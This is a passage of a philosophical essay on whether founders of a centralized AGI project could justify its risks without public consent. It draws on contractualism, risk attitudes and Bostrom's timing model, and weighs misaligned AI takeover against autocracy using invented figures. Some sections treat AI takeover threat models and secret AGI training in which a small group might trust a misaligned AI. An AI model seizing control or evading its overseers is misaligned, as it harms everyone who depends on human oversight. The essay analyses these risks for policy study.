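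Elections are a much better substitute. Citizens let their representatives decide many dangerous matters, including whether to go to war, and few people think a government needs each citizen's permission. Häggström relies on this kind of collective authority. He accepts that individual informed consent is unsuited to projects that affect whole societies, since a veto for everyone would have stopped most of the technological progress that made people richer. But he denies that AI companies may therefore go ahead as they please. He expects their plans to disrupt every part of the labor market and transform society even if nothing goes catastrophically wrong, and he thinks that doing this without clear democratic consent looks like an injustice to everyone. He compares Sam Altman of OpenAI unfavorably with a taxi driver who wants to jump a gap in an opening bridge to save five minutes, because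 the driver at least asks his passengers.

In Häggström's view, democratic consent would require elections in which the risks of AI were central to the campaign and voters were well informed about them. In August 2025, he saw neither condition being met. Few government decisions meet this standard. Voters choose between parties with positions on taxes, immigration and much else, so a candidate who mentioned an AGI project once and then won could not claim that voters had approved it. This hardly matters for an ordinary policy, because voters can reverse it at the next election. They might be unable to reverse an AGI project, which is a good reason to ask for a clearer mandate than usual.

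A vote would not remove the second half of Hansson's dilemma. If the whole world voted and 60 percent approved, the project would still endanger 3.2 billion people against their will. MacLean (1986) notes in *Consent and the Justification of Risk Analysis* that it is hard to say what counts as the consent of the governed when opinions are divided. A vote would still improve the founders' position, because the losing side would have been asked, and people who live under democratic government have some reason to accept being outvoted.

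No such world vote is expected, and a national one would leave out most of the people at risk. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's population. MacAskill's nine founding countries have less than a tenth, so even unanimous approval there would not amount to consent from everyone else. A national government can claim that its own voters authorized it to protect them, but those voters cannot authorize it to endanger other people.

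There may also be limits on what voters can authorize at home. Democracies let citizens delegate many decisions but do not let them give up the right to vote. A majority that approved the project would put that right at risk for the minority and future citizens as well as for itself. An election therefore gives weaker permission for the project than for a tax or a highway. This doesn't rule out the project, because the race to build AGI also puts democracy at risk.

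The founders' most promising precedent is public health, where governments protect people without asking each of them. No one expects every driver and pedestrian to consent to a change in traffic rules, even though it can affect how many people die on the roads. Governments also ban smoking in bars, and in an epidemic they may confine people to an area. The founders could describe a centralized project as the same sort of measure, meant to protect people from a takeover by misaligned AI rather than from a disease.

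Part of this argument is sound. Like the argument from self-defense, it would justify a government in stopping companies from training dangerous systems, even if the companies did not agree. The precedent gives much less support for imposing the added danger of autocracy. The encyclopedia lists features that make robust consent more necessary, including high risk, large effects on people's lives, controversy about values, and practitioners who have conflicts of interest and little supervision. The project would have the first three. Without strong outside checks it would also have the fourth, since the people who judged the risk worth taking might gain permanent power, unlike a health ministry that changes a speed limit.

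Doctors may treat an unconscious patient in an emergency without waiting for consent, and some researchers test emergency treatments on such patients and explain the study to them afterward. The founders, however, could ask at least some of the people they would endanger, even if the race is an emergency too, as they might argue. If they had only a few weeks to act, they might be justified in acting first and seeking approval later. They would then have to make sure that people could still refuse, which a project that had already become an autocracy would not allow.

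### Secrecy

All these substitutes except hypothetical consent depend on people knowing about the project. People cannot object to a plan they have not heard of, or vote against a politician for supporting it. But those running a centralized project would be tempted to keep it secret, because one supposed advantage of centralization is better protection against spies.

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (April 2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, predicted that AGI developers would keep their work secret. He guessed that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before they announced it, and he expected leaders with AGI to wait longer because they would fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a government shutdown. A few dozen people might then be responsible for checking whether the most advanced AI could be trusted.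 An equally small group of executives and White House officials would decide which warnings to take seriously, what the AI was for, and whom it should obey if the company and the government disagreed.

Kokotajlo expects the leaders to tell the president, because a president who already knows about the project is more likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor than to investigate the complaint. This is a problem for the idea that elected officials can consent on the public's behalf, because the president could approve the project while Congress and the voters knew nothing about it.

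Secrecy kept the public from consenting to the risks of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Its leaders worked hard to hide it from Congress, partly because they feared losing their funding. Some of its physicists worried that the first test might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. According to Häggström, three of them studied the question and thought this very unlikely, but wrote in their report that further work was "highly desirable." The test went ahead in July 1945. The atmosphere did not ignite, but the people whose lives depended on the calculations had no chance to ask for better ones. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the project than Congress did, so the secrecy did not even keep out the main rival.

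Kokotajlo objects to secrecy because he thinks a small, isolated group is likely to trust a misaligned AI and, if the AI does obey them, will be tempted to use it against everyone else. He does not argue from consent, but the facts he describes would also mean that the public had not agreed to the risk.

Kokotajlo's remedy is selective openness. Companies would publish what their best internal systems can do and let at least ten thousand outside researchers test them. They would also publish a *safety case*, a document explaining why they believe they are not endangering the public, and let their employees criticize it freely. The model weights would stay secret. Kokotajlo admits that some dangerous people would learn of new capabilities sooner. He once thought openness would make the race worse, but now believes rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway.

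Medical law has a similar test for what to disclose. One legal standard requires doctors to tell patients whatever a reasonable person would find relevant, which includes the main risks of a treatment but not every technical detail. A reasonable citizen would want to know that the project existed, how likely its own staff thought a takeover was, who gave the AI its orders and how the public could remove those people. She would not need the model's weights, so a project could keep secret what a thief would want and still tell voters most of what they needed to know. The Trump administration's refusal to release even its framework for testing AI models suggests that governments will not make such disclosures by default.

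Openness would make consent possible but would not by itself amount to consent. Kokotajlo concedes that under his proposals the same few people would still make the important decisions, though after hearing from many more critics. People who read the safety case and rejected it would be as exposed to the risk as before.

### What the lack of consent changes

Consent is more plausibly one way to justify a serious risk than a strict requirement, and those who cannot get it must justify the risk some other way. Nobody has consented to the present race to build AGI either, so if lack of consent were enough to forbid an arrangement, a government that could not stop all development would again have no permissible choice.

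Without consent, the founders of a centralized AGI project would have a heavy burden of justification. A surgeon whose patient has given informed consent does not have to prove to outsiders that the operation is worth the risk, because the patient has decided that for herself. The founders would be deciding it for billions of people who disagree about how bad autocracy would be. They would have to offer reasons those people could accept, with evidence that does not depend on trusting the founders.

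The reason consent is missing also matters. A government can be excused for not holding a world referendum it has no way to hold, but not for hiding the project from its own legislature or refusing to consult other countries when it has time. If it avoids asking because it expects people to say no, it has evidence that they do not consider the trade a good one.

The founders might answer that they do not need consent if the project lowers each person's total risk. Someone who pulls a stranger out of the path of a truck does not ask permission first, even if the stranger may break an arm in the fall.

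## May people object to a project that makes each of them safer overall?

If a centralized AGI project would lower the total danger facing every person alive, its founders could truthfully tell each person that the project was in their interest. This is the strongest argument for going ahead without consent, because nobody would have to bear a loss for somebody else's benefit. An objector would also be in an awkward position, since she would be choosing greater danger for herself as well as for everyone else.

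The argument fails if the project puts some people in more danger. It may fail even if the project puts no one in more danger, because making people safer might not be enough to justify deciding for them.

### Justifying a risk to each person

The founders' argument fits naturally with *contractualism*, a moral theory developed by the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism* (Suikkanen 2019) explains that people may reject a principle only because of what it does to them personally. The strength of a person's complaint against an option depends on how much she stands to lose from it, and different people's complaints cannot be combined. The right option is the one that makes the strongest individual complaint as weak as possible.

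Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, retells Scanlon's best-known example. Jones has had an accident in a television station's transmitter room and is getting extremely painful electric shocks. His colleagues can rescue him only by interrupting a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. No viewer would lose nearly as much as Jones, so contractualists would stop the broadcast even if a billion people were watching. For the same reason, they would not accept a centralized project merely because it did more good than harm in total. The founders would have to justify it to each person separately.

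It is less clear what contractualists should say about risk. In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) imagines a virus that will kill a million young children unless they get a vaccine. Only one of three possible vaccines can be produced.

| | Result | Strongest complaint *ex ante* | Strongest complaint *ex post* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralyzed | A paralyzed leg | A paralyzed leg |
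| Vaccine 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
| Vaccine 3 | 999,000 children stay healthy and 1,000 known children die | Death | Death |

From the *ex ante* standpoint, a complaint depends on the person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A one in 1,000 chance of death gives a child a much weaker complaint than the certainty of a paralyzed leg, so Vaccine 2 is best and Vaccine 3 worst. From the *ex post* standpoint, a complaint depends on the harm somebody will foreseeably suffer, whoever that turns out to be. About 1,000 children will die after receiving Vaccine 2, and at least one death is practically certain, so ex post contractualists choose Vaccine 1, even though it leaves a million children with a paralyzed leg.

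Frick defends the ex ante standpoint by considering one child at a time. Rüger (2018) illustrates the argument with numbers in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*. Suppose that for a child called Ann, full health is worth 10, life with a paralyzed leg is worth 8, and death is worth 0. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 for certain. Vaccine 2 gives her a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death, for an expected value of 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whoever chooses Vaccine 2 can justify it to each child, including those who die, as the best choice for that child at the time.

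This reasoning supports the *ex ante Pareto principle*, which holds that we should choose an option if it has higher expected utility for every person than any other option. Rüger finds the argument "very seductive" but rejects it.

Another advantage of Frick's position is that it permits ordinary life. Suikkanen notes that the ex post standpoint seems to forbid aviation and bridge building, because somebody will foreseeably die and no single passenger gains as much as that person loses. Fried (2012) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that many of the principles contractualists have proposed are really forms of aggregation (adding up different people's gains and losses). She thinks the others would rule out all action if applied to everyday risks. Ex ante contractualists can avoid this version of the problem of paralysis, because being able to cross a bridge is worth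 each person's small chance of dying on it.

### The condition an AGI project must meet

The founders can use Frick's argument only if the project is in each person's interest. Whether it is depends on *d*, how bad autocracy would be for that person relative to a misaligned takeover. As before, her expected loss is the chance of takeover plus *d* times the chance of autocracy.

Let *t*₀ and *a*₀ be the chances of takeover and autocracy without the project, and *t*₁ and *a*₁ the chances with it. The project benefits a person if

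*t*₁ + *d* × *a*₁ < *t*₀ + *d* × *a*₀.

If the project raises the chance of autocracy, this is the same as

*d* < (*t*₀ − *t*₁) / (*a*₁ − *a*₀).

For someone to gain from the project, *d* must be smaller than the fall in takeover risk divided by the rise in autocracy risk. On the basic figures, both changes are ten percentage points, so the limit is 1. Someone whose *d* is 0.5 therefore gains, but someone whose *d* is 1.2 loses, because her expected loss rises from 0.26 to 0.28.

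Better safeguards would raise the limit. If the chance of autocracy rose only to 10 percent, the project would benefit everyone whose *d* was below 2. But if centralizing reduced the chance of takeover only to 15 percent, and the chance of autocracy still rose to 15 percent, the limit would be 0.5. With Hadshar and Davidson's low estimate of takeover risk, the limit would be lower still. If a merger reduced that risk from 8 to 7 percent while the chance of autocracy rose by ten points, the project would benefit only people who thought autocracy less than a tenth as bad as a takeover.

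The founders want to claim that they made each person safer, so the highest individual *d* must be under the limit, not just the average.

### How much worse or better autocracy would be

Some people would rather die than live under a dictator, even though many of a dictator's subjects fall in love, raise children and enjoy their work. For people with this preference, *d* is above 1 even if a takeover would kill them. During a Cold War crisis over Berlin, Time magazine reported a Gallup poll that asked people in Britain whether they would rather be "Red than dead." Of those asked, 31 percent chose to be Red, 21 percent preferred nuclear war to Communist rule, and 48 percent refused to answer. Only 3 percent of Britons thought they had a good chance of surviving such a war.

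The question was loaded, and people may sound braver to a pollster than they would be if they faced the choice. Communist rule in Europe also ended, whereas nobody could remove the autocrats considered here. Still, the poll is some evidence that *d* was above 1 for a sizable minority and below 1 for a larger group. If opinion about AGI is similar, the project in the basic figures would be against the interests of a great many people.

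A person's circumstances matter too. If autocracy became universal, someone who already lives under a dictator would lose less than a citizen of a free country. A journalist or a member of a persecuted religion has more to fear from a new ruler than most people do. Parents may care most about how their children would live, and think a long future without freedom is worse than a short one.

A misaligned takeover might also be less bad than extinction, which would raise *d*. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, by Tom Davidson, leans toward the view in its title. Developers train AI systems to be kind and honest and can monitor them closely, while evolution often rewarded people for selfishness. A person who would seize the world is also likely to be much worse than average, and may be sadistic or vengeful in a way that an AI with strange goals would not be. Davidson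 also gives reasons for the opposite view. An AI takeover would mean that training had at least partly failed, so the AI's values might be alien to ours. A human ruler with complete security and enormous wealth might have little reason to mistreat anyone.

Much of this comparison is about how well the future would go as a whole. A contractualist complaint concerns only what one person stands to lose, so a wasted future in space hardly strengthens it. Sadism and revenge matter more, because their victims could suffer fates worse than death. Others think a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. In a discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* on LessWrong, a forum where people have long debated AI risk, one commenter recalled that several members had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better. So people who have thought hard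 about *d* disagree even on whether it is above or below 1.

### Different attitudes to risk

Two people with the same *d* may still disagree about the project because one of them is more cautious. The philosopher Lara Buchak argues that it can be rational to give the worse outcomes of a gamble more weight than their probabilities alone would. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others’ risk attitudes and the long-run future*, explains that her theory starts with the value of the worst outcome, then adds each successive improvement multiplied by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. For a cautious person, the function might be the square of the probability, which gives the worse half of the possibilities three times as much weight as the better half.

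Caution makes no difference on the basic figures. The chance of escaping both disasters is 75 percent with or without the project, so everyone prefers the arrangement with the lower chance of the disaster they fear more. Caution can matter if the project has better safeguards and the chance of autocracy rises only to 10 percent. For someone whose *d* is 1.9, just under the limit of 2, the project then lowers the expected loss from 0.295 to 0.29, so an ordinary calculation slightly favors it.

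Buchak's method can be applied to her case by scoring autocracy as 0, a takeover as 0.9 and escaping both as 1.9. With several projects, she has a 95 percent chance of avoiding autocracy and a 75 percent chance of escaping both disasters, so the result is 0.9 × 0.95² + 1 × 0.75², or about 1.375. With one project, those chances are 90 and 80 percent, so the result is 0.9 × 0.90² + 1 × 0.80², or 1.369. She is now slightly better off without the project, although her estimates of how likely and how bad each outcome is have not changed. Her caution lowers the limit on *d* from 2 to about 1.84.

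Buchak holds that people who choose for others should not impose their own attitude to risk. If they do not know how cautious the others are, they should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude. She suggests that caring five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities is close to the reasonable limit. The founders of an AGI project are probably more willing to gamble than most people, so this rule would require them to set aside much of their optimism. The rule would also make the project harder to justify to anyone who fears autocracy more than takeover.

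Mogensen doubts that the rule works for future generations. If a takeover could end humanity, most future people would exist in only some of the possible outcomes, and it makes no sense to ask how good the gamble is for someone who may never exist. He finds the rule more plausible when a choice does not affect who exists, so it is easiest to apply to people who are already alive.

### When the project helps some people and harms others

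It is very unlikely that everyone's *d* is below the limit. If it isn't, some people would gain from the project in prospect and others would lose, so the ex ante Pareto principle would not apply. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* discusses routine activities with this feature and notes that they cannot be broken down into identical gambles for each person, the way Frick breaks down the vaccine case.

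Contractualists can still compare the strongest complaints. On the basic figures, a person who prefers the project loses 0.1 × (1 − *d*) if the founders abandon it. Her loss cannot exceed 0.1 unless she would welcome autocracy. A person who opposes the project loses 0.1 × (*d* − 1) if they go ahead, which has no upper limit. If her *d* is 4, she loses 0.3. So if even one person's *d* is above 2, she has a stronger complaint against the project than anyone could have against the race. This comparison assumes that a takeover would be equally bad for everyone, which is roughly right for people of similar ages.

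This nearly gives the most fearful person a veto. Contractualists could reply that only reasonable complaints count, but it isn't obviously unreasonable to think that lifelong torture would be several times as bad as death.

Rüger describes another of Frick's cases that raises a similar difficulty. A miner called Jones will die unless his employers pay for an expensive rescue. For the same money, they could reduce the risk of a fatal accident from 3 to 1 percent for each of 100 other miners, which would save two lives on average. Frick would rescue Jones, who has the strongest complaint because each of the others would miss out on only a two-percentage-point reduction in risk. If there were 1,000 other miners, however, reducing their risk would save twenty lives on average, and Frick concedes that ex ante contractualism goes too far in still favoring Jones. He would supplement it with a concern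 for people's well-being in general. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can turn to a different one whenever it gives the wrong answer.

The founders could likewise argue that they may override a few people with an extreme fear of autocracy for the sake of billions. But this would differ from their original argument, because they could not tell those few people that the project was in their interest.

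### Victims nobody can identify in advance

Suppose safeguards are good enough that the project improves every person's prospects. Rüger argues that contractualists should still not accept the ex ante standpoint, which judges the project by those prospects, because it makes what is right depend on ignorance about who will suffer.

In his example, a villain has shut 26 hostages in separate boxes and will kill them all unless you choose one of two options. He can shoot at one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the other 25, which are made of heavy glass. The heavy glass will stop the bullets, but the hostages behind it will be left with minor permanent scars. On a scale where death is 0 and full health is 10, the scars reduce a life to 9.5. If you know that a woman called Zeta is in the ordinary glass box, contractualists will tell you to save her, because nobody else's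 complaint is nearly as strong as hers.

Then the villain makes the boxes opaque, so neither you nor the hostages know who is in the weak one. Each hostage now has an expected value of 9.52 if the villain shoots at the 25 strong boxes and 9.62 if he shoots at the weak one. Under the ex ante Pareto principle, you should let him kill the person in the weak box. Rüger cannot see why making the boxes opaque should make it right to kill one person to spare others a few scars. He adds that the answer depends on how many people are in the strong boxes, although contractualists were supposed to avoid deciding by numbers.

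An autocracy would also have victims whom nobody could identify in advance. Suppose it would imprison and torture one person in a hundred, and that it would be five times as bad as a takeover for those people and half as bad for everyone else. Then *d* is 0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 5, or 0.545, for each person. On the basic figures, the project reduces everyone's expected loss from about 0.227 to 0.182, so an ex ante contractualist would approve of it.

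The ex post view leads to the opposite answer. Steuwer suggests that ex post contractualists should consider whoever would be worst off in each outcome and discount that person's complaint by the chance that the harm never happens. The worst-off person's discounted loss would be 0.20 + (0.05 × 5) = 0.45 with several projects and 0.10 + (0.15 × 5) = 0.85 with one. A takeover would harm everyone about equally, but an autocracy would harm some people far more than others, so an ex post contractualist has more reason to fear the project than the average *d* would suggest.

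Rüger's objection is nevertheless weaker here than in the glass boxes case, where one person dies so that others can avoid a minor injury. The founders would be trying to prevent a takeover that could kill everyone, including the people an autocrat would have tortured. Frick could fairly say that those people, not knowing their fate, would have wanted the project too.

Steuwer defends a position between Frick's and Rüger's. He thinks that victims whose fate is already settled have a full-strength complaint, even if nobody knows who they are. In his example, the government can divert a dangerous dust cloud over California, where it would kill the one resident with a particular genetic predisposition. That resident would be certain to die, so she can object to a 100 percent risk rather than a risk of one in forty million. If a roulette wheel instead picked the victim at random after the decision,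 nobody could object so strongly beforehand, and Steuwer would allow the risk.

On this view, whether people can object depends on how an autocrat would choose his victims. If he would target everyone who had once criticized him online, what people have already written determines whether he would target them. Each of these critics faces the increase from 0.45 to 0.85, whether or not they know it, and can object to the project on that basis. If he would choose victims on a whim, they have no such complaint in advance. Real autocrats choose victims in both ways. Some likely targets would also be easy to identify before the project began, and their complaint would be strong even on Frick's view.

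*Frege's Puzzle and the Ex Ante Pareto Principle* suggests that the principle is incomplete, because whether an option is better for everyone can depend on how we describe the people affected. In the case of the opaque boxes, Zeta has a one in 26 chance of death if we think of her by name, but "the person in the weak box" is certain to die. The paper favors a stricter reading, on which an option must be better for people however we describe them. The founders would find that much harder to satisfy, because they would have to show that the project was also better for "the people an autocrat would torture."

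### Deciding as if one knew the outcome

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) give another argument against the ex ante Pareto principle. Adam and Bill are ten-year-olds who will go blind unless a stranger called Teresa treats them. One medicine would leave both with considerably impaired sight, which is worth 0.8 to each. The other would leave one child with perfect sight, worth 1, and the other with a severe impairment, worth 0.65, with an equal chance of each child getting the better result. The second medicine has the higher expected value for each child, at 0.825.

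Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve assume that Teresa rightly gives extra weight to whoever ends up worse off. She would choose the first medicine if she knew that Bill would be the unlucky child, and also if she knew that Adam would be. So although she does not know which child it will be, she can work out that she would choose the first medicine if she did, and they think it would be irrational to choose anything else.

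This argument does not count against the AGI project in the same way. With full information, the founders should centralize if the competing companies would cause a takeover and a single project would not, but they should not if their own project would end in autocracy and the race would turn out well. Since they don't know which of these is true, they cannot work out in advance which choice full information would favor. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve accept that their principle gives no guidance in such cases, and they mention cases in which everyone does well or badly together. That is largely true of AGI, since a takeover would be a disaster for everybody at once.

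Another of their points does apply to the founders. If Teresa could easily find out how a medicine would affect each child and didn't bother, she could not defend her choice to Bill by saying that it had looked good for him at the time. Likewise, the founders cannot rely on favorable guesses about the risks if a few months of testing would have given them better estimates.

### Rules that are in everyone's interest beforehand

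Suikkanen describes a different problem, which originally led Scanlon to reject the ex ante standpoint. A rule might pick a very small number of people at random and force them to undergo painful and dangerous medical experiments. Before the draw, everyone could expect to gain from the rule, because medicine would advance and few people would be chosen. But it would still be wrong to force someone to take part.

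Frick responds by requiring a justification to each person at every step, not only at the start. The lottery might be justifiable to everyone before anyone knows who has lost. But the researchers must later act on one particular person who has nothing to gain, and they cannot justify that step to her.

The same requirement would apply to the founders of an AGI project. They might be able to justify starting it, when it improves everyone's prospects, but they could not rely on that justification years later if the chairman had begun to dismiss inspectors and give the AI secret instructions. They would have to ask again whether continuing was in each person's interest, and by then it might not be. Frick's theory therefore favors a project that people can stop, and does not support one that is judged only at the start and cannot be corrected later.

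### Making people safer without asking them

Frick's vaccines are for young children, and Adam and Bill are ten. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve say they chose children to keep respect for autonomy out of the discussion. Someone has to decide for a child, and the child's interests are the obvious guide. A competent adult can decide for herself, like the Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion. The fact that an AGI project would benefit her is therefore not enough to justify the founders in imposing it on her.

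Pulling a stranger out of the path of a truck is different because the rescuer has no time to ask and gains no power over the stranger afterward. The founders of a centralized AGI project would have time to consult at least some of the people they hoped to rescue, and might end up ruling them.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve would partly resist this appeal to autonomy. They argue that we need to defer to people's wishes only about choices they have a right to make. The medicines belong to Teresa, so she does not violate anyone's autonomy by choosing the one that neither Adam nor Bill would have preferred, even if they are adults. The founders could similarly say that nobody else has a right to decide how they use their own computers. But this defense is limited, because choosing who governs them is one of the clearest rights citizens have, and the project would put that right at risk.

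The role of the decision-maker also matters. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think an agent whom people have put in charge of their interests may have good reason to choose what gives them the best prospects. A democratic government can claim to be such an agent for its own citizens, though it also has other duties. The founders of an American project could not claim this role for people in Nigeria or Indonesia.

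The founders have a good reply. A patient who refuses a transfusion risks only her own life, but nobody can refuse an AGI project for herself alone. Stopping the project for one objector would override everyone who wanted it. So it is reasonable to give a lot of weight to the fact that the project would benefit everyone, and an objector who would be safer has a weaker complaint than one whom the project endangers.

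A person whom the project makes safer overall can still complain that its founders made a decision that was partly hers. They could partly answer that complaint by giving her a real share in running the project and a way to help end it. She might also point out that they have compared their project only with an unregulated race, when a well-regulated group of companies might have made her safer than either.

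## What should the project be compared with?

Whether a centralized AGI project would make people safer depends on the *baseline*, meaning what would happen without it. The founders would naturally choose an unregulated race, because almost anything looks good compared with that. But a government could also regulate several companies, or try to stop everyone from building AGI for now, and the project compares less well with those options.

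### Several regulated companies

Suppose regulators inspect the leading companies and can halt a dangerous training run. In the invented figures below, this cuts the risk of takeover from 20 to 12 percent. It also gives officials some new power over AI, so the risk of autocracy rises by one percentage point.

| | Misaligned takeover | Autocracy | Neither | Expected loss if *d* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
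| Several unregulated projects | 20% | 5% | 75% | 0.225 |
| Several regulated projects | 12% | 6% | 82% | 0.15 |
| One centralized project | 10% | 15% | 75% | 0.175 |

For someone who thinks autocracy is half as bad as a takeover, the single project is better than the unregulated race but worse than regulation. The choice of baseline also changes how many people the project benefits. The limit on *d* falls from 1 in the comparison with the race to (0.12 − 0.10) / (0.15 − 0.06), or about 0.22, in the comparison with regulation. The project is therefore better than regulation only for people who think autocracy is less than about 22% as bad as a takeover.

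The founders might answer that regulation could fail. If a failed attempt leaves the unregulated race in place, at *d* = 0.5 regulation must have more than a two-thirds chance of success to be the better choice. Hadshar and Davidson are fairly optimistic about regulation, but someone who gave it a 50% chance should prefer the project on these figures.

That calculation assumes that a government gets only one try. If it could regulate first and merge the companies only after regulation failed, its expected loss would be 0.15 or 0.175, which is never worse than merging at once. Merging first and regulating later would be much riskier, since a project that had become an autocracy would not let anyone break it up. The founders would need to show that there was no time to try regulation first.

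They could also fairly object that the table compares good regulation with a badly designed project. Hadshar and Davidson describe a project that would let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them, and that would be barred from lobbying politicians or investing in the media. If such rules kept the risk of autocracy to 8 percent, the project's expected loss would be 0.14, the lowest of all. But Hadshar and Davidson doubt that the rules would last, because a monopolist that shares its systems only as a matter of policy can later stop sharing them.

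### Not building AGI for now

If nobody would otherwise build AGI, the project reduces no risk from AI. It creates a 10 percent chance of takeover and a 15 percent chance of autocracy, which only AGI's benefits could justify.

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks benefits are a weak justification for harming people without their consent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Seana Shiffrin, ‘Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm’* sets out her main example. A rich man can give away his money only by dropping gold bricks from a balloon, and one of them breaks a man's arm. The injured man may be better off overall, since he keeps the gold, but Shiffrin thinks he is entitled to damages. She thinks a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her out of the water owes her nothing, because he saved her from a greater harm. The lecture notes suggest another explanation: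 the woman would certainly have agreed to be rescued, while the man under the balloon might not have agreed to be hit.

The founders resemble the rescuer if the alternative is the race, but they seem to be dropping gold bricks if the alternative is not building AGI. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) in effect denies the second claim. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly from age-related and other medical causes that an aligned superintelligence might be able to cure. He therefore compares building it to risky surgery for a fatal condition rather than to Russian roulette.

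His simplest model compares building superintelligence immediately with never building it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any *x* below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the assumed medical progress. If people gained only 20 extra years, *x* would have to be below one in three.

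Bostrom's calculation does not include autocracy, but it can be extended to do so. If a takeover kills everyone and people also live 1,400 years under an autocracy, then on the illustrative figures the project still beats never building AGI unless a year under the autocracy is almost five times as bad as an ordinary year is good. Life in a torture camp may be that bad, and the same medicine would prolong it for centuries.

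Never building AGI is also an easy alternative for the project to beat. Bostrom's other models allow for delay, during which safety research reduces the risk while people go on dying of other causes. If the project's 10 percent risk of takeover halved with each year of work, then under his basic formula the founders should wait about a year and a half, until the risk was about 3.4 percent. If progress were slower, launching at once might be better because waiting would gain too little. For many parameter settings, he recommends moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully.

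Not building AGI has political dangers of its own. A government might need powerful surveillance to enforce a ban, and Bostrom warns that this could push the world toward totalitarianism. If the ban exempted national security, work might move into the military, where there is less democratic oversight and a greater danger of a coup. He also thinks a single dominant developer could keep postponing AGI indefinitely, which companies under competitive pressure would be unlikely to do.

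These arguments support building AGI, but not centralizing it. Regulated companies could presumably cure the same diseases, so the medical benefits give little reason to prefer a single project. Bostrom does not claim that his analysis supports any particular policy. He considers only people who already exist, and human extinction would look much worse if he also counted future generations. The comparison with surgery also doesn't settle who should decide, since a heart patient normally chooses whether to have the operation.

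### "Others will build it anyway"

The founders can reject a world without AGI as the baseline if others are certain to build it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that authoritarian countries would carry on even if companies in every democracy stopped. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei is affirming a commitment to race and ruling out most attempts to do anything about it.

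Philosophers have long discussed the argument that somebody else would do it anyway. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) describes Jonathan Glover's example of a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons because somebody else would otherwise take it. Glover defends the view that only consequences matter, and on that view it is hard to see what is wrong with taking the job if refusing would change nothing. MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, appeal to the opposite intuition. In their example, an arms trader can sell weapons to a brutal dictator, who will use them to murder civilians and would otherwise buy them from a competitor. They think the trader should refuse, because selling the weapons would make him an active party to the murders.

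The argument is more persuasive when acting prevents something worse. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a captain will shoot twenty villagers unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. If Jim agrees, he kills someone who would have died anyway, and the other nineteen live. The founders of an AGI project are in Jim's position only if their project replaces more dangerous ones. A company that simply joins the race adds to the danger, so it is not even in the arms trader's position. If each project runs an independent 10 percent risk of causing a takeover, adding a third project raises the total risk from 19 to 27 percent.

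Competitors can also use the argument to excuse one another. Suppose three companies can build AGI, and each points out that the other two will do so anyway. Each is right about the others, but together they create the situation they cite, and they could avoid the danger by all stopping. A company that sincerely regrets the race would offer to stop if its rivals did, and would support rules that bind them all. If its rivals have refused such an offer, it has a much better claim to be choosing its least bad option.

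A government cannot defend the project by arguing that others would build AGI anyway if those others are companies it has the power to stop. It can make that argument about foreign developers, but then it has to consider how likely they are to succeed and how soon. At *d* = 0.5, and leaving aside AGI's benefits, the expected loss is 0.175 from the project and 0.225 from the race. If the result of not starting the project would be either the race or no AGI at all, the founders must be at least 78 percent sure of the race for the project's expected loss to be no higher. Being sure that somebody will build AGI eventually isn't enough, because several extra years of safety research might make it less dangerous.

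A merger would also remove most of the "others" that each American company can now cite to justify its own work. The project's board could cite only developers outside the project, and if it had a comfortable lead over them, it could pause. The unregulated race might therefore be the right baseline for deciding whether to found the project but the wrong one for deciding whether to start its most dangerous training run.

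### Imposing a risk and allowing one

So far, a risk the founders create and a risk they fail to prevent have counted equally in the figures. Many philosophers think there is a stronger reason not to harm people than to prevent an equal harm to them. Unruh (2023) calls this the constraint against doing harm in *The constraint against doing harm and long-term consequences*.

MacAskill and Mogensen illustrate the constraint with a case by Philippa Foot. A driver is hurrying to rescue five people from the incoming tide, but a walker who cannot get out of his way is on the only path that would get him there in time. Most people think he must not run over the walker, even though the five will drown. They then give a version that involves risk. A sealed box contains a pair of enchanted dice. If you shake the box, you get a dollar, and the roll saves someone's life if it is below average and kills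 someone otherwise. Anyone who accepts the constraint should leave the box alone, because a chance of saving a life does not make up for a similar chance of killing someone.

One way to apply this to AGI is to count an imposed risk *k* times as heavily as one that the founders merely allow. Applied to the increase in autocracy risk, this changes the condition for the project to benefit someone to

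*k* × *d* × (*a*₁ − *a*₀) < *t*₀ − *t*₁.

As before, *a* is the chance of autocracy and *t* is the chance of takeover, without the project (0) and with it (1). If *k* is 2 and *d* is 0.5, both sides equal 0.10 and the project has no advantage over the unregulated race. If *k* is higher, the race is preferable. Nobody knows the right value of *k*, but it does not have to be large to change the verdict.

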